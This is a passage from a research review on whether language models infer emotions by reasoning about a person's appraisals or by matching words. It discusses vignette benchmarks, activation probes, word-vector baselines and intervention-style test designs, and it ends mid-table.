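- **Accountability:** John holds himself mainly responsible, blames Bill, thinks they share the responsibility, or the text does not mention it.

Three settings and three wordings of each vignette bring the total to 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 432 items. OpenAI's o3-mini and three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) chose John's most likely emotion from six options. Their answers matched the label from theory 52.0% (Llama) to 57.9% (Gemma) of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

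These scores depend on a questionable answer key. The theory's predictions allow anger, disappointment or regret when John cooperates and Bill defects, so a sensible answer could count as wrong.

For most emotions, the effect of fairness on the models' intensity ratings depended on the outcome, while accountability hardly mattered. The researchers had expected the models to rate John angriest when Bill betrayed him and John held Bill responsible, but blaming Bill did not produce the highest anger ratings. In people, other people's responsibility is about as closely linked to anger as unfairness is (.37 and −.39 in Yeo and Ong's tables). The models' ratings depended on fairness but little on responsibility, even though their answers to direct questions reflected who John held responsible.

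Some models also applied fairness too mechanically. Gemma gave high anger ratings whenever John thought the outcome was unfair, even if he had taken the whole prize. Yeo and Jaidka think the model linked unfairness directly to anger without accounting for the rest of the story.

The result for accountability is less clear. If Bill promises to split and then steals, readers already know whom to blame, and a sentence saying so adds little. The scale had only three points, from "not angry" to "very angry", so a betrayed John's rating may already have been at the top. No people answered these vignettes, so we do not know whether the accountability sentence would have changed their ratings either.

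The researchers also reversed 150 items, giving the models John's emotion and asking what had happened. The models mostly attributed anger, disappointment and regret to Bill betraying John, and rarely to both players defecting, which also leaves John with nothing. People who watched the *Golden Balls* clips also rarely recognised mutual stealing, so a model can depart from theory in a way that resembles human error.

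Later studies had more favourable results. *Too Categorical to be Human* cites two in which models reproduced the expected links between appraisals and emotions: the study of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 that Tak describes, and a 2026 evaluation framework by Thejll-Madsen, Yongsatianchot and Marsella in *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing*.

### Models have read the theory

A model that rates an angry character's situation as unfair may be repeating what it has read about appraisal theory rather than applying the theory. When Yongsatianchot, Theill-Madsen and Marsella (2023), in *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, asked GPT-4 for the theory's main factors, it listed relevance, implications, coping potential, normative significance and future expectancy. It then wrote a joyful story and marked where each factor appeared.

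Leaving psychology textbooks out of the training data would not solve the problem. Novels, advice columns and customer complaints often describe people who are angry because someone cheated them. A model can learn from these texts that "unfair" and "angry" go together, which is enough to produce some of the expected correlations.

Models easily produce such patterns in role-play. In the questionnaire study, ChatGPT and GPT-4 rated control lower and self-blame higher when told to answer as a person with depression, as theory predicts. Yongsatianchot and colleagues caution that the models may only have learned a stereotype. Theory also predicts that depressed people make more use of ways to soothe themselves, such as calming self-talk or drinking, but the models' answers showed less.

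Because a model can pass by repeating what it has read, its failures are more informative than its successes. GPT-4 could name coping potential as part of the theory, yet did not rate conflicts as more controllable than losses. It made a similar mistake when asked which team a spectator supported, given the spectator's emotions. It answered all 22 questions about football correctly but got eight wrong about Quidditch, the game in the Harry Potter books. Four of those mistakes involved a team that caught the golden snitch, worth 150 points, while 160 points behind. GPT-4 could state how many points the snitch was worth, but used this in its answers only after the researchers had asked about it.

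Researchers could also look at the links where theorists' predictions and human data differ. Theorists predicted that anger would depend on whether the person understood what was happening, but the average correlation was not significant. They did not predict the link between anger and threat, which was as strong as the one between anger and blame. A model whose ratings come from textbook theory should show the first link but not the second, while one that has learned from how people describe their lives should show the reverse. Neither result would prove that the model reasons about the situation, and newer models may also have been trained on the meta-analysis.

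The regression cannot show whether the model inferred the appraisals or the emotion first. A model might recognise a typical guilt story, label it as guilt, and then produce matching appraisal ratings. Its ratings would look the same if it had worked out the appraisals first. Asking about appraisals and emotions in separate conversations prevents the model from copying its earlier answers, but the model could still associate the story with guilt in both.

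*Too Categorical to be Human* describes an experiment in which altering a model's internal representations of appraisals changed the emotion it inferred. The experiment comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025), which also used probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The probes detected appraisals in the later layers but not the early ones. These results are limited evidence that appraisals help to produce the answer, because a learned association between unfairness and anger could work in the same way.

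### How emotions arise, or how people explain them

Psychologists disagree about what appraisal theory describes. Some think appraisals cause emotions, so Amy would be disappointed because she judges that the college's decision is bad for her. Others think the theory describes folk psychology, the everyday ideas people use to explain emotions. Tak and Gratch note that both views could be right.

Ratings cannot easily show whether an appraisal causes an emotion, because the same person usually reports both. Someone who is already angry may decide that the event must have been unfair. The two ratings will then correlate even though the judgment did not cause the anger.

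Language models make the problem worse, since they learn from what people write about emotions. If GPT-4's ratings follow appraisal theory, that may show only that it has learned how people explain emotions, so the match is not independent evidence about what causes emotions.

However, folk psychology may be the right target for a test of understanding others. A friend who works out that Amy is disappointed uses everyday ideas about goals and setbacks, not a scientific account of how disappointment arises. We would still say the friend had reasoned about Amy's feelings, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model just for using the same ideas. Tak and Gratch add that folk theories often capture real causes.

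This is a good reply to the objection that models have learned only a folk theory, but it means researchers should compare models with what human observers infer from the same vignettes, rather than with what theorists predicted. If people also ignored the sentence about whom John blames, a model that ignored it would be doing well.

The theory people state may also differ from the one they use. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, people and models ranked the appraisals by how well they separate pairs of emotions, such as guilt and shame. The researchers compared these rankings with how well each appraisal actually separated the emotions in the ratings. The average correlation was up to .55 for the models and .06 for people. Noise in the human ratings may account for some of this difference. If the difference is real, a model whose ratings closely follow its stated theory is behaving less like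 a human observer.

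## Is the model reading the situation or matching words?

Suppose a language model reads a story about a widow and correctly answers that she is grieving. There are three possible explanations:

- **The text names the emotion.** The story contains "grief" or "heartbroken", and the model picks it out.
- **The text contains words that usually accompany the emotion.** "Urn" and "funeral" often appear near "grief" in other texts, so the model can link them to it without working out what happened.
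- **The model works out what the event means to the person.** It infers that the widow has lost someone she loved.

All three usually lead to the same answer, because people tend to describe sad events with sad words. To tell them apart, researchers have to remove the telling words while keeping the event, or change the event while keeping the words. They have four main controls:

| Control | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
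|---|---|---|
| Remove emotion words and their synonyms | Reading off a named emotion | Other words that hint at the emotion |
| Add a neutral version with the same people, setting and length | Clues from the people, setting or length | Words that differ between the two versions |
| Run a simple program that sees the words but not their order | Nothing by itself, but it shows how far words alone can go | Whether the model does more than the program |
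| Change one detail and keep nearly all the words | Most hints from accompanying words | Learned associations with that detail |

### Stories without emotion words

Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, tested the first explanation with 96 vignettes that convey emotions only through circumstances and behaviour. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 12 for each of eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance. In one about grief, a kitchen table is laid for two, but one plate is untouched and the coffee is cold. A man's photo and a small urn stand across from a woman's seat. Keeman also wrote 96 neutral texts on the same topics.

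Keeman later expanded this collection into *AIPsy-Affect*, which includes a pair about a college fund. In the rage version, a father has thrown the papers for his daughter's fund across the floor. The fund's balance is zero. His brother signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to escape notice, and made the last one in the week he told the father to save more for the girl. The father picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

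In the neutral version, the father has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by 4% over the quarter, and the six transactions are automatic deposits. The brother co-signed the original account, and the latest deposit dates from the week the two men met for dinner. The father checks the account on his phone and updates a spreadsheet. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long.

Neither version contains a word for anger, and both involve the same family and the same fund, so a model that tells them apart is not relying on emotion words or on the topic. But it could still be relying on other words that appear in only one version, such as the zero balance and withdrawal form in the first or the growth and spreadsheet in the second.

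### Probes and AUROC

Keeman looked for emotion in the models' activations rather than relying on their written answers. As a model processes a text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a list of numbers, called activations. The smallest model in this study used 2,048 numbers per list.

Researchers train probes on such lists. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Researchers choose the weights using some of the texts, then check the scores on texts the probe has not seen.

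Researchers often summarise a probe's results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For a probe that looks for emotional text, this is the probability that a randomly chosen emotional text scores higher than a randomly chosen neutral one. Guessing gives .5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three emotional texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three neutral texts score 5, 2 and 1. The emotional text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 4 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or .89.

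When there are several emotions, researchers usually calculate an AUROC for each emotion against the others and take the average. This average can be high even when the probe often picks the wrong emotion. A story about grief might score higher for grief than most other stories do, but even higher for terror. Keeman gives chance for eight emotions as 12.5%, which is correct for accuracy, but guessing still gives an AUROC of .5.

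A probe also cannot show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) found that two small models, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B, hardly depended on emotion information that was easy to read from their activations. A probe that saw only how strongly each tweet matched eight emotions told positive tweets from negative ones with 89% and 91% accuracy. Removing the emotion information from the activations lowered the models' own accuracy at the same task by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than random changes of similar size did. On film reviews, the extra losses were under one point and not statistically significant.

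### Results from six small models

Keeman tested six models from 2024: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each before and after training to follow instructions. Probes separated the emotional vignettes from the neutral texts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least .999 in every model.

Identifying which of the eight emotions a vignette conveyed was slightly harder. For comparison, Keeman used 80 texts from crowd-enVENT that did contain emotion words:

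| Model | With emotion words | Without emotion words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.000 | .954 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | .999 | .933 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.000 | .988 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.000 | .981 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | .989 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 1.000 | .987 |

The drop was 1% to 2% for the larger models and 5% to 7% for the smallest. Keeman concludes that models have two separate processes. One detects that something emotional is happening, even without emotion words, and the other identifies the emotion and partly relies on those words.

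The results show that these models can detect emotion in text that doesn't name it. They are weaker evidence that missing emotion words caused the drop, because the two sets of texts differ in other ways. The crowd-enVENT texts are short first-person accounts, while the vignettes are third-person narratives that average about 116 words. Adding emotion words to the same vignettes would have been a fairer test.

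The probe might also separate emotional from neutral text almost perfectly because it detects vivid writing, since the emotional vignettes are more vivid than the neutral ones. To check, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional texts about subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. A probe on Llama 3.2 1B Instruct gave them an average probability of .04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional, which makes vividness an unlikely explanation. But these texts deliberately leave out human stakes and relationships, and the matched neutral texts include people but aren't vivid. Neither set tests how the probe would treat a vivid story about people in which nothing emotional happens.

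The separation also appeared early, within the first 9% to 38% of each model's layers. Keeman interprets this as rapid detection of emotional significance. Early separation would be equally expected if individual words were enough to identify the answer, since a model has information about those words before it has done much to combine them.

Keeman also ran two experiments that went beyond probes. The first switched off attention, the part of a layer that carries information between words, in one layer at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, this cut accuracy by more than 20% for only one of the 16 layers when the texts contained emotion words, but for at least 12 when they did not. This suggests that the small model had to combine more information to identify emotions in the vignettes, although their greater length could have the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, no single layer had such a large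 effect for either kind of text.

In the second, Keeman copied activations from a text with emotion words into the model while it processed a vignette about a different emotion. This succeeded in all 17 attempts. Keeman takes this to mean that the copied activations carry a general signal that something is emotional, which helps the model identify the vignette's own emotion. However, the paper defines success as a shift towards the emotion of the copied text. By that definition, the result would instead mean that the activations carried over the specific emotion.

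### Checking the vignettes themselves

*AIPsy-Affect* contains 480 items: 192 intense vignettes, 192 matched neutral versions, 48 milder vignettes, and 48 vivid texts without emotion. It used three standard language tools to check whether the wording revealed the emotions.

The first was a lexicon that links English words to eight emotions. A slightly smaller share of words matched it in the intense vignettes (6.0%) than in the neutral versions (7.1%), and the matches barely distinguished the eight emotions.

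The second was VADER, a lexicon that scores words as positive or negative. It still separated the two halves, because of words such as "death", "died", "wrong" and "block", which do not name emotions. VADER's scores also matched the intended emotions poorly, with stories about rage scoring slightly positive and stories about amazement clearly negative.

The third was a small neural network that takes context into account and was trained to recognise emotions. It rated the intense vignettes as more emotional than the neutral versions (an average probability of .44 against .24), with the milder ones in between (.29). But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the intense vignettes, compared with 82.5% for crowd-enVENT texts with emotion words. This was worse than the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories, because it leaned towards disgust for most of the eight emotions.

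*AIPsy-Affect* presents these results as evidence that the emotion lies in the situation and not in the vocabulary. The reported statistics allow a closer look. They include Mann–Whitney's *U*, which counts the pairs in which an item from one group scores higher than an item from the other. Dividing by the total number of pairs gives the AUROC:

AUROC = *U* / (*n*₁ × *n*₂)

Dividing *U* by the number of pairs (192 × 192 = 36,864) gives an AUROC of .73 for the neural network (*U* = 27,032) and .31 for VADER (*U* = 11,500.5). For VADER, the neutral text scored as more positive in the other 69% of pairs, so a word list that ignores context separated the halves almost as well (.69) as a network that uses context. Both scored well below the probes' near-perfect results on the earlier vignettes, but unlike the probes, neither was trained on these texts.

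The missing check is a words-only classifier trained on the vignettes. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, ran such a check on another collection of matched stories. They had language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty. Each story about one opposite was matched with a story about the other that had the same premise and characters. A classifier that used only single words and two-word phrases separated the opposites with a median AUROC of .986, so matching the premise and characters clearly does not make the vocabulary match. For example, "sorry" appeared in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one.

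Scherbakov and colleagues also tested whether a model's representation depends on these telling words. For ten of the pairs, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". For eight of those pairs, the difference between the model's average activations for the two kinds of story hardly changed direction. They take this as evidence that the activations reflect the concept and not just its typical vocabulary. But the stories still contained many other words that were more common on one side, and these could have kept the direction stable.

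Keeman acknowledges that no independent panel validated the original 96 vignettes, and *AIPsy-Affect* reports no test with human readers of the larger set, all of which one person wrote. Keeman cites the models' near-perfect separation as a sign that the vignettes are emotionally significant, but the same result cannot both validate the vignettes and show that models understand them. Some of the intended emotions may be hard for anyone to identify. Readers might well call a vignette about vigilance "fear", for instance. Without a human accuracy figure like the one Skerry and Saxe collected for their stories, nobody can compare a model's performance on these vignettes with a person's.

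### How much words alone can do

Sofroniew and colleagues also used stories that avoid naming the emotion. To find representations of 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they had the model write 12 stories for each combination of an emotion and one of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms. They then calculated a vector for each emotion by averaging the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for the other emotions.

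The original stories were not released. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design. Hollowell alone checked 300 of them by hand. All but two clearly depicted the intended emotion, and none used the banned word or an obvious variant, so the ban worked as intended in that sample.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, asked how well a method with no understanding of sentences could identify emotions in such stories. It uses static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers (here 300 per word) that a program learns from the company each word keeps in a large body of text. "Urn" and "funeral" get similar vectors because they occur near similar words. The method works like this:

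1. Average the vectors of all the words in a story. This discards their order.
2. For each emotion, average the results for its training stories and subtract the average for the other emotions. This gives a direction for the emotion.
3. Measure how far a new story lies in each emotion's direction, and choose the emotion with the highest score.

The stories came from an independent replication in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 12 emotions under the same ban. It often broke the ban, and 493 of its 1,300 texts had to go, almost all for naming an emotion. Barenholtz used stories on 75 topics for training and tested the method on 188 stories about 25 other topics. A second version used no stories at all, only the static vectors of the 12 emotion names. The ranges cover three sets of word vectors:

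| Method | Right emotion chosen | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Directions learned from stories | 41–51% | .84–.88 |
| Directions from the emotion names alone | 28–33% | .75–.80 |
| Guessing | 8.3% | .50 |

Banning the emotion word does not remove the clues, because a writer who cannot say "grief" still has to convey it by mentioning things like funerals, empty chairs and old photographs. These same words accompany "grief" in other texts. Barenholtz points to an example story that Sofroniew and colleagues give for "desperate". It never uses the word, but the man in it is facing arrest, he has lost his job, and his wife has left him.

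The same holds for text that wasn't written to avoid emotion words. Barenholtz applied the method to the Reddit comments in GoEmotions, which have labels for 27 emotions, and got an average AUROC of .79 to .82. Removing every comment with an emotion word or a synonym took out about a quarter of the comments but lowered the AUROC only slightly, to between .78 and .81.

Associations of this kind can also mislead researchers who look inside a model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes three features in a Llama model that responded most strongly to text about boredom, excitement and confusion. However, the "boredom" feature raised the probability of the word "waiting", the "excitement" feature that of "festival" and "concert", and the "confusion" feature that of "street" and "sidewalk". The features seem to represent typical scenes more than emotions.

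### What the word vectors cannot show

The baseline shows that a simple method can find the answer, but not that language models use it. Barenholtz did not run a language model on the same 188 stories, so the results do not show how much better one would do. Sofroniew and colleagues also used Claude, a larger model than the one that wrote these stories, and it might rely less on stock vocabulary.

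Beating the baseline would not prove that a model understands the situation either. Static vectors capture word associations poorly, because "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". A language model could do better just by learning which phrases go with which emotions. Barenholtz therefore treats the baseline as a lower bound on what word associations can achieve.

In one comparison using sentences about pain, static vectors separated painful situations from a mixed set of other situations with an AUROC of .85 to .88, and 25 language models reached .91 to 1.00. The difference was larger for intense positive experiences, which static vectors distinguished from pain only weakly (.66 to .71), while every language model reportedly separated the two.

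Hollowell compared word-level information with later processing in one model, Gemma 2 27B. Before the first layer, the model has only a fixed vector for each word or piece of a word. Emotion vectors built from these had a correlation of .48 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, compared with .72 about two thirds of the way through the model. For arousal, or how intense and activated an emotion is, the correlation rose from .18 to .67. Pleasantness is thus largely available from the words, while the representation of arousal depends more on later processing.

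That work still depends on how the stories are written. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built emotion vectors in two small models, Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, using stories the two models had written. In both models, the vectors' correlation with human arousal ratings reached at least .41 with Gemma's stories but no more than .21 with Apertus's. The researchers suggest that Gemma's stories contain more cues to arousal, such as descriptions of bodily reactions.

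Hollowell also gives some evidence that an emotion vector doesn't just detect the emotion's name. Of the documents that activated Gemma's vectors most strongly, 148 contained the emotion word, but the activation peaked on that word in only nine. However, the location of the peak is a poor guide to what the vector detects, because about half of all the vectors' strongest peaks fell on numbers, punctuation, spaces or words such as "the".

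### Changing one number

A graded scenario varies one quantity and keeps almost all the other wording the same. In one that Sofroniew and colleagues gave to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more, with only the stated dose changing between versions. Emotion vectors responded to the rising dose before the model began its reply.

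The wording cannot explain why the model reacts differently to different doses, because it is equally cheerful at every dose. A dose of 1,000 mg is normal for an adult, while 9,000 mg is more than twice the usual daily maximum. To react differently, the model has to connect the number with the drug. Barenholtz notes that averaged word vectors cannot test such scenarios, and considers the scenarios, together with experiments that alter a model's activations, the most likely source of evidence about the model itself.

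Scherbakov and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, using their own vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites. They varied the amounts of Tylenol, ibuprofen and cough syrup. To check whether the vectors simply responded to larger numbers, they also wrote a control prompt in which the user had walked between 1,000 and 9,000 steps. In all three models, the vectors they selected rose with the amount of each drug and hardly changed with the number of steps.

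The way the researchers chose vectors weakens this result. For each model, they showed the two vectors whose response to the drugs most exceeded their response to the steps. Among more than a thousand vectors, some are likely to show that pattern by chance, and they plotted only one random direction for comparison. They could have chosen the vectors using Tylenol alone and then tested them on the other prompts. Choosing a vector for fear or danger in advance would have been better still.

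Even a clean result could come from matching words. Texts that mention 9,000 mg of Tylenol are probably often about overdoses, so the model may have learned to associate the whole phrase with danger. Testing several drugs helps, since each has its own safe range. Researchers could also invent a drug and state its safe dose in the prompt, so the model would have to compare two numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

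To test affective reasoning, a graded scenario must also change a detail that matters to the person whose emotion is being inferred, and that person must know about it. The user in the Tylenol prompt says they feel great and shows no sign of knowing about the danger. If a fear vector rises with the dose, it reflects how dangerous the situation is, or how an informed listener might react, rather than what the user feels.

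### Ruling out both word-based explanations

The strongest test would use pairs of vignettes that contain exactly the same words in a different order. Two kinds are easy to write:

- **Swap the people.** "The brother robbed the sister" becomes "The sister robbed the brother". In each case, the model has to say how the sister feels. She is probably angry in the first and may feel guilty in the second.
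- **Swap the numbers.** "Amy needed 70 points to get into the college she wanted, and scored 75" becomes "Amy needed 75 points to get into the college she wanted, and scored 70". She is happy in the first and disappointed in the second.

Neither kind names an emotion, and averaged word vectors are identical for both versions. Gandhi and colleagues' stories about Amy come close to this design, since every version contains one acceptance and one rejection. Researchers can also keep the event fixed and change only how the person appraises it. A full test would combine several controls:

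1. **Check the vignettes with people.** Keep the pairs for which most readers name a different emotion in each version.
2. **Vary the details.** In some pairs, 75 points should be enough for a place, and in others too few. The sister should be the thief as often as the victim. Otherwise a model could learn that high scores or certain people go with certain emotions.
3. **Train a words-only classifier on the same items.** Test it on new topics, as for the model. If it does better than chance, the wording still gives something away.
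4. **Use unfamiliar situations.** Include invented exams, games or medicines and explain their rules in the text, so that the model cannot rely on phrases it has seen before.
5. **Score whole pairs.** Give credit only if the model answers both versions correctly.

Scoring whole pairs matters because a model that answers "angry" every time gets half of the individual questions about the sister right. With two answer options, random guessing gets both versions right 25% of the time. A method that ignores word order gives both versions the same answer, so it gets no pair right.

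## Does the model's answer change when only the person's appraisal changes?

An intervention test keeps the event the same, changes how the person sees it, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Suppose Nadia's cat gets out through an open back door and a car hits it. One version continues, "Nadia thinks that Tom, not she, left the door open." The other continues, "Nadia thinks that she, not Tom, left the door open." Both versions use the same words in a different order, and the cat is equally badly hurt in both.

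Appraisal theorists expect Nadia to feel angry if she blames Tom and guilty if she blames herself. The theory predicts the direction of the shift but not its size, so researchers also need people to rate both versions. The ratings below are invented, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Emotion | People, if she blames Tom | People, if she blames herself | Model, if she blames Tom | Model, if she blames herself |
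|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at Tom | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Guilt | 2 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Sadness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The model's ratings of anger and guilt change in the right direction, but only a quarter as much as people's. Sadness is a useful check because its ratings should be about the same in both versions. Each person should rate only one version, since people who see both will notice what changed and may exaggerate its effect. For the same reason, the model should rate each version in a separate conversation.

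Nadia's feelings depend on what she believes, even if she is wrong. Researchers can therefore tell the reader in both versions that a delivery driver left the door open. A model that answers from the facts and ignores Nadia's belief would then give the same answer both times. *CogToM* (2026), a set of tests of reasoning about other minds, includes items based on a similar idea from child psychology, in which two characters believe different things about the same event and the reader has to predict their different emotions.

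### Two people at the same event

Bommana, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this kind of contrast on a larger scale in *Chiaroscuro for Emotions*. They used GPT-5.2 to write 1,000 one-sentence scenes in which the same event pleases one person and upsets another. In one scene, a door wedge catches with a loud thump. A daughter inside her bedroom knows the door will stay shut, while her mother in the hallway thinks someone is forcing it. The correct answers are relief for the daughter and fear for the mother.

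Seven models chose one of five emotions for each person. Their F1 scores, averaged across emotions and out of 100, ranged from 59.9 for Qwen3.5-9B to 67.3 for GPT-5.5, compared with 93.0 for two human annotators. The human score is inflated because the same two annotators produced the answer key. When they agreed, both were automatically correct, and they settled the other cases together. Working separately, they had chosen the same positive emotion 83.9% of the time and the same negative emotion 88.5% of the time. These agreement rates are a fairer but rough comparison, and they are still well above the models' scores.

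The test does not show whether models can tell who is pleased and who is upset, because they chose from five positive emotions for one person and five negative emotions for the other. GPT-5.5 was least accurate on the positive emotions. It recognised joy in only 20% of cases, often choosing relief instead.

The two people in a scene may also differ in more than their appraisals. In one scene, Maya wins a raffle and Lena comes second, so a model can use the result alone to tell their feelings apart. Changing one person's belief, as in Nadia's story, is a cleaner test.

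### Replacing the experiencer's explanation with an observer's

In CAREBench, experiencers and observers explained their appraisals of the same stories in writing. Sun and colleagues used the cases where they disagreed as ready-made interventions:

1. For each of the 22 rating statements, select stories for which the experiencer and an observer gave ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint. For example, the experiencer might give "Someone else is responsible for this situation" a 2 out of 5, and the observer a 4.
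2. Give the model the story with the experiencer's explanations and record its predictions.
3. Give it the same story with the observer's explanations instead, and record its predictions again.
4. Calculate how far the model's prediction moved, and how far the observer's rating was from the experiencer's. If several observers qualify for a story, average the changes.
5. Correlate the model's changes with the human differences across the selected stories.

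In the example, the human difference is 4 − 2 = +2. If the model's rating rises from 2 to 4 when it gets the observer's explanations, the change in its rating matches the human difference.

The table compares how each model's appraisal ratings responded with how well it named negative emotions from the story alone.

| Model | F1 for negative emotions | Correlation between its rating changes and human differences |
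|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .639 | Moderate to strong for most statements |
| GPT-5.2 | .630 | Moderate to strong for most statements |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .617 | Moderate to strong for most statements |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .601 | Weaker |
| PsyLLM | .593 | Weaker |
| EmoLLaMA 13B | .532 | Close to zero |

Llama and PsyLLM named negative emotions almost as well as Qwen, but their answers tracked the change of explanation less closely. PsyLLM had the lowest error of the six models at predicting appraisal ratings from the story alone (.349). It may have learned how people typically appraise such events and relied on this even when the explanation described a different appraisal. EmoLLaMA, a model trained specifically to analyse emotions, hardly changed its answers when the explanation changed.

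Sun and colleagues also correlated changes in predicted emotions with changes in appraisals. In most models, again except EmoLLaMA, predictions of how positive or negative the person felt responded strongly, especially to changes in goal congruence. Claude, GPT and Qwen also changed their negative emotion labels in the expected direction for most appraisals. Positive labels responded less in every model.

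These correlations mainly test whether the model's answers move in the right direction. Ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint differ by at least two points on a five-point scale, so a model can get a high correlation just by moving the right way each time. Researchers could also regress the model's changes on the human differences and report the slope, which would be 1 if the model's answers moved as far as people's and 0.2 if they moved a fifth as far.

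The overall pattern of links between appraisals and emotions is more reliable than any single link. Sun and colleagues calculated 484 correlations for each model, pairing each of 22 appraisals with each of 22 emotion measures. Even if a model ignored the explanations, about 24 of these correlations would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

The swap also does not isolate a single appraisal. An observer's explanations cover all five core dimensions, so a story selected for a disagreement about blame may also bring in a different view of control. The human ratings being compared come from two people, who may use the scale differently, rather than from one person in two states of mind.

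Predicting an appraisal rating from an explanation can also be easy. In one story, a basketball fan said he had not felt in control because he was only watching the game from home. A model needs little more than reading comprehension to predict a low rating for "This situation is under my control." Working out how that lack of control affected his emotions is a harder test.

### When the model writes the explanation

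In a related experiment, Sun and colleagues added explanations to the stories. Some came from the experiencer, and the rest came from the model under test, which wrote them after reading only the story. The table shows how each kind of explanation changed the error in the model's appraisal ratings (a minus sign means an improvement). The last column shows the change in F1 for negative emotions (a minus sign means a decline).

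| Model | Error with the story alone | Change with experiencer's explanation | Change with own explanation | Change in F1 with own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .357 | −.019 | +.017 | −.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | .365 | −.022 | +.011 | −.103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | .430 | −.036 | +.020 | −.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .395 | −.052 | −.033 | −.073 |
| PsyLLM | .349 | −.002 | +.022 | −.039 |
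| EmoLLaMA 13B | .443 | −.009 | +.001 | −.017 |

The experiencers' explanations reduced the error for every model, though only slightly for PsyLLM. The models' own explanations increased it for most models, with Llama the clear exception. They also made all six models worse at naming negative emotions.

When Sun and colleagues gave the four open models one of the experiencers' explanations at a time, an explanation about responsibility, control or certainty mostly improved predictions of the appraisal it described. Longer text alone would not explain this pattern.

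Exaggeration may be one reason the models' own explanations did harm. The basketball fan just said that he had been watching from home. Claude, answering for him, wrote that watching the team struggle and losing money on the bet had made him feel "completely powerless and frustrated". Claude was right that he had no control, but its wording suggests a much stronger reaction than his. The researchers also presented the explanation to the model as part of the narrator's own account, so any wrong guess appeared as fact in the next question.

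Step-by-step reasoning helped models with Gandhi and colleagues' stories, which state what the character wants and believes. Reasoning may help a model combine the facts in a story, but it cannot recover facts the story leaves out.

These results are a reason not to treat a model's explanation as a record of how it reached its answer. Sun and colleagues asked for explanations and emotion labels in separate tasks. Adding GPT-5.2's explanations lowered its labelling F1 from .630 to .527. If the explanations had only spelled out what the model already took into account when labelling, adding them should have made little difference. They must have introduced something new or given some details more weight.

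Reasoning that a model writes just before its answer may influence that answer more. To test this, researchers could let a model reason about Nadia, change "she blames Tom" to "she blames herself" in its reasoning, and then ask how she feels. If the model still answers "angry", the edited sentence probably did not determine its answer. But the model may also have disregarded the edit because it contradicts the story, so researchers should ask whom Nadia blames and check whether the model still answers "Tom".

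### New words and irrelevant changes

An observer's explanation adds new words as well as a new appraisal. A model could respond to "frustrating" or "my fault" without connecting it to the story. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prove causal reasoning. A baseline that averages word vectors would probably shift too. Researchers could run this baseline on both versions to see how much of the model's shift it reproduces.

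The same problem affects tests based on cognitive restructuring, a therapy technique in which people learn to reinterpret upsetting situations. *Exploratory Study into Relations between Cognitive Distortions and Emotional Appraisals* (2025) reports that automatic appraisal ratings became more positive after such reframing. The change is in the expected direction, but reframed thoughts are also likely to contain more positive words.

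Small edits to a scenario help isolate the effect of the person's appraisal, but only if they change that appraisal. The matched pairs in *AIPsy-Affect* change the event itself, from a threat or loss to something routine. The Tylenol prompts that Sofroniew and colleagues used change the dose but not the user's appraisal of it.

Yeo and Jaidka came closer to changing only the appraisal with their Prisoner's Dilemma vignettes, which varied whom John blamed. The models' appraisal ratings changed accordingly but their emotion ratings hardly did, so a model can identify an appraisal without using it to infer an emotion.

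A fair test also needs edits that should not change the answer. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote maths problems in an emotional tone without changing the maths. Accuracy typically fell by 2 to 10 percentage points across 18 models, and by 1% to 3% for GPT-5.4 and o3. Tone could therefore also affect a model's emotion ratings, even when the person's appraisal stays the same.

Researchers studying political opinions have already combined the two kinds of edit. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a test that included rewordings with the same meaning and edits that reversed it. Larger models were less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, but wording still affected them. For Nadia's story, a set of edits might look like this:

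| Edit | Expected change in Nadia's emotions |
|---|---|
| She blames herself instead of Tom | Less anger at Tom, more guilt |
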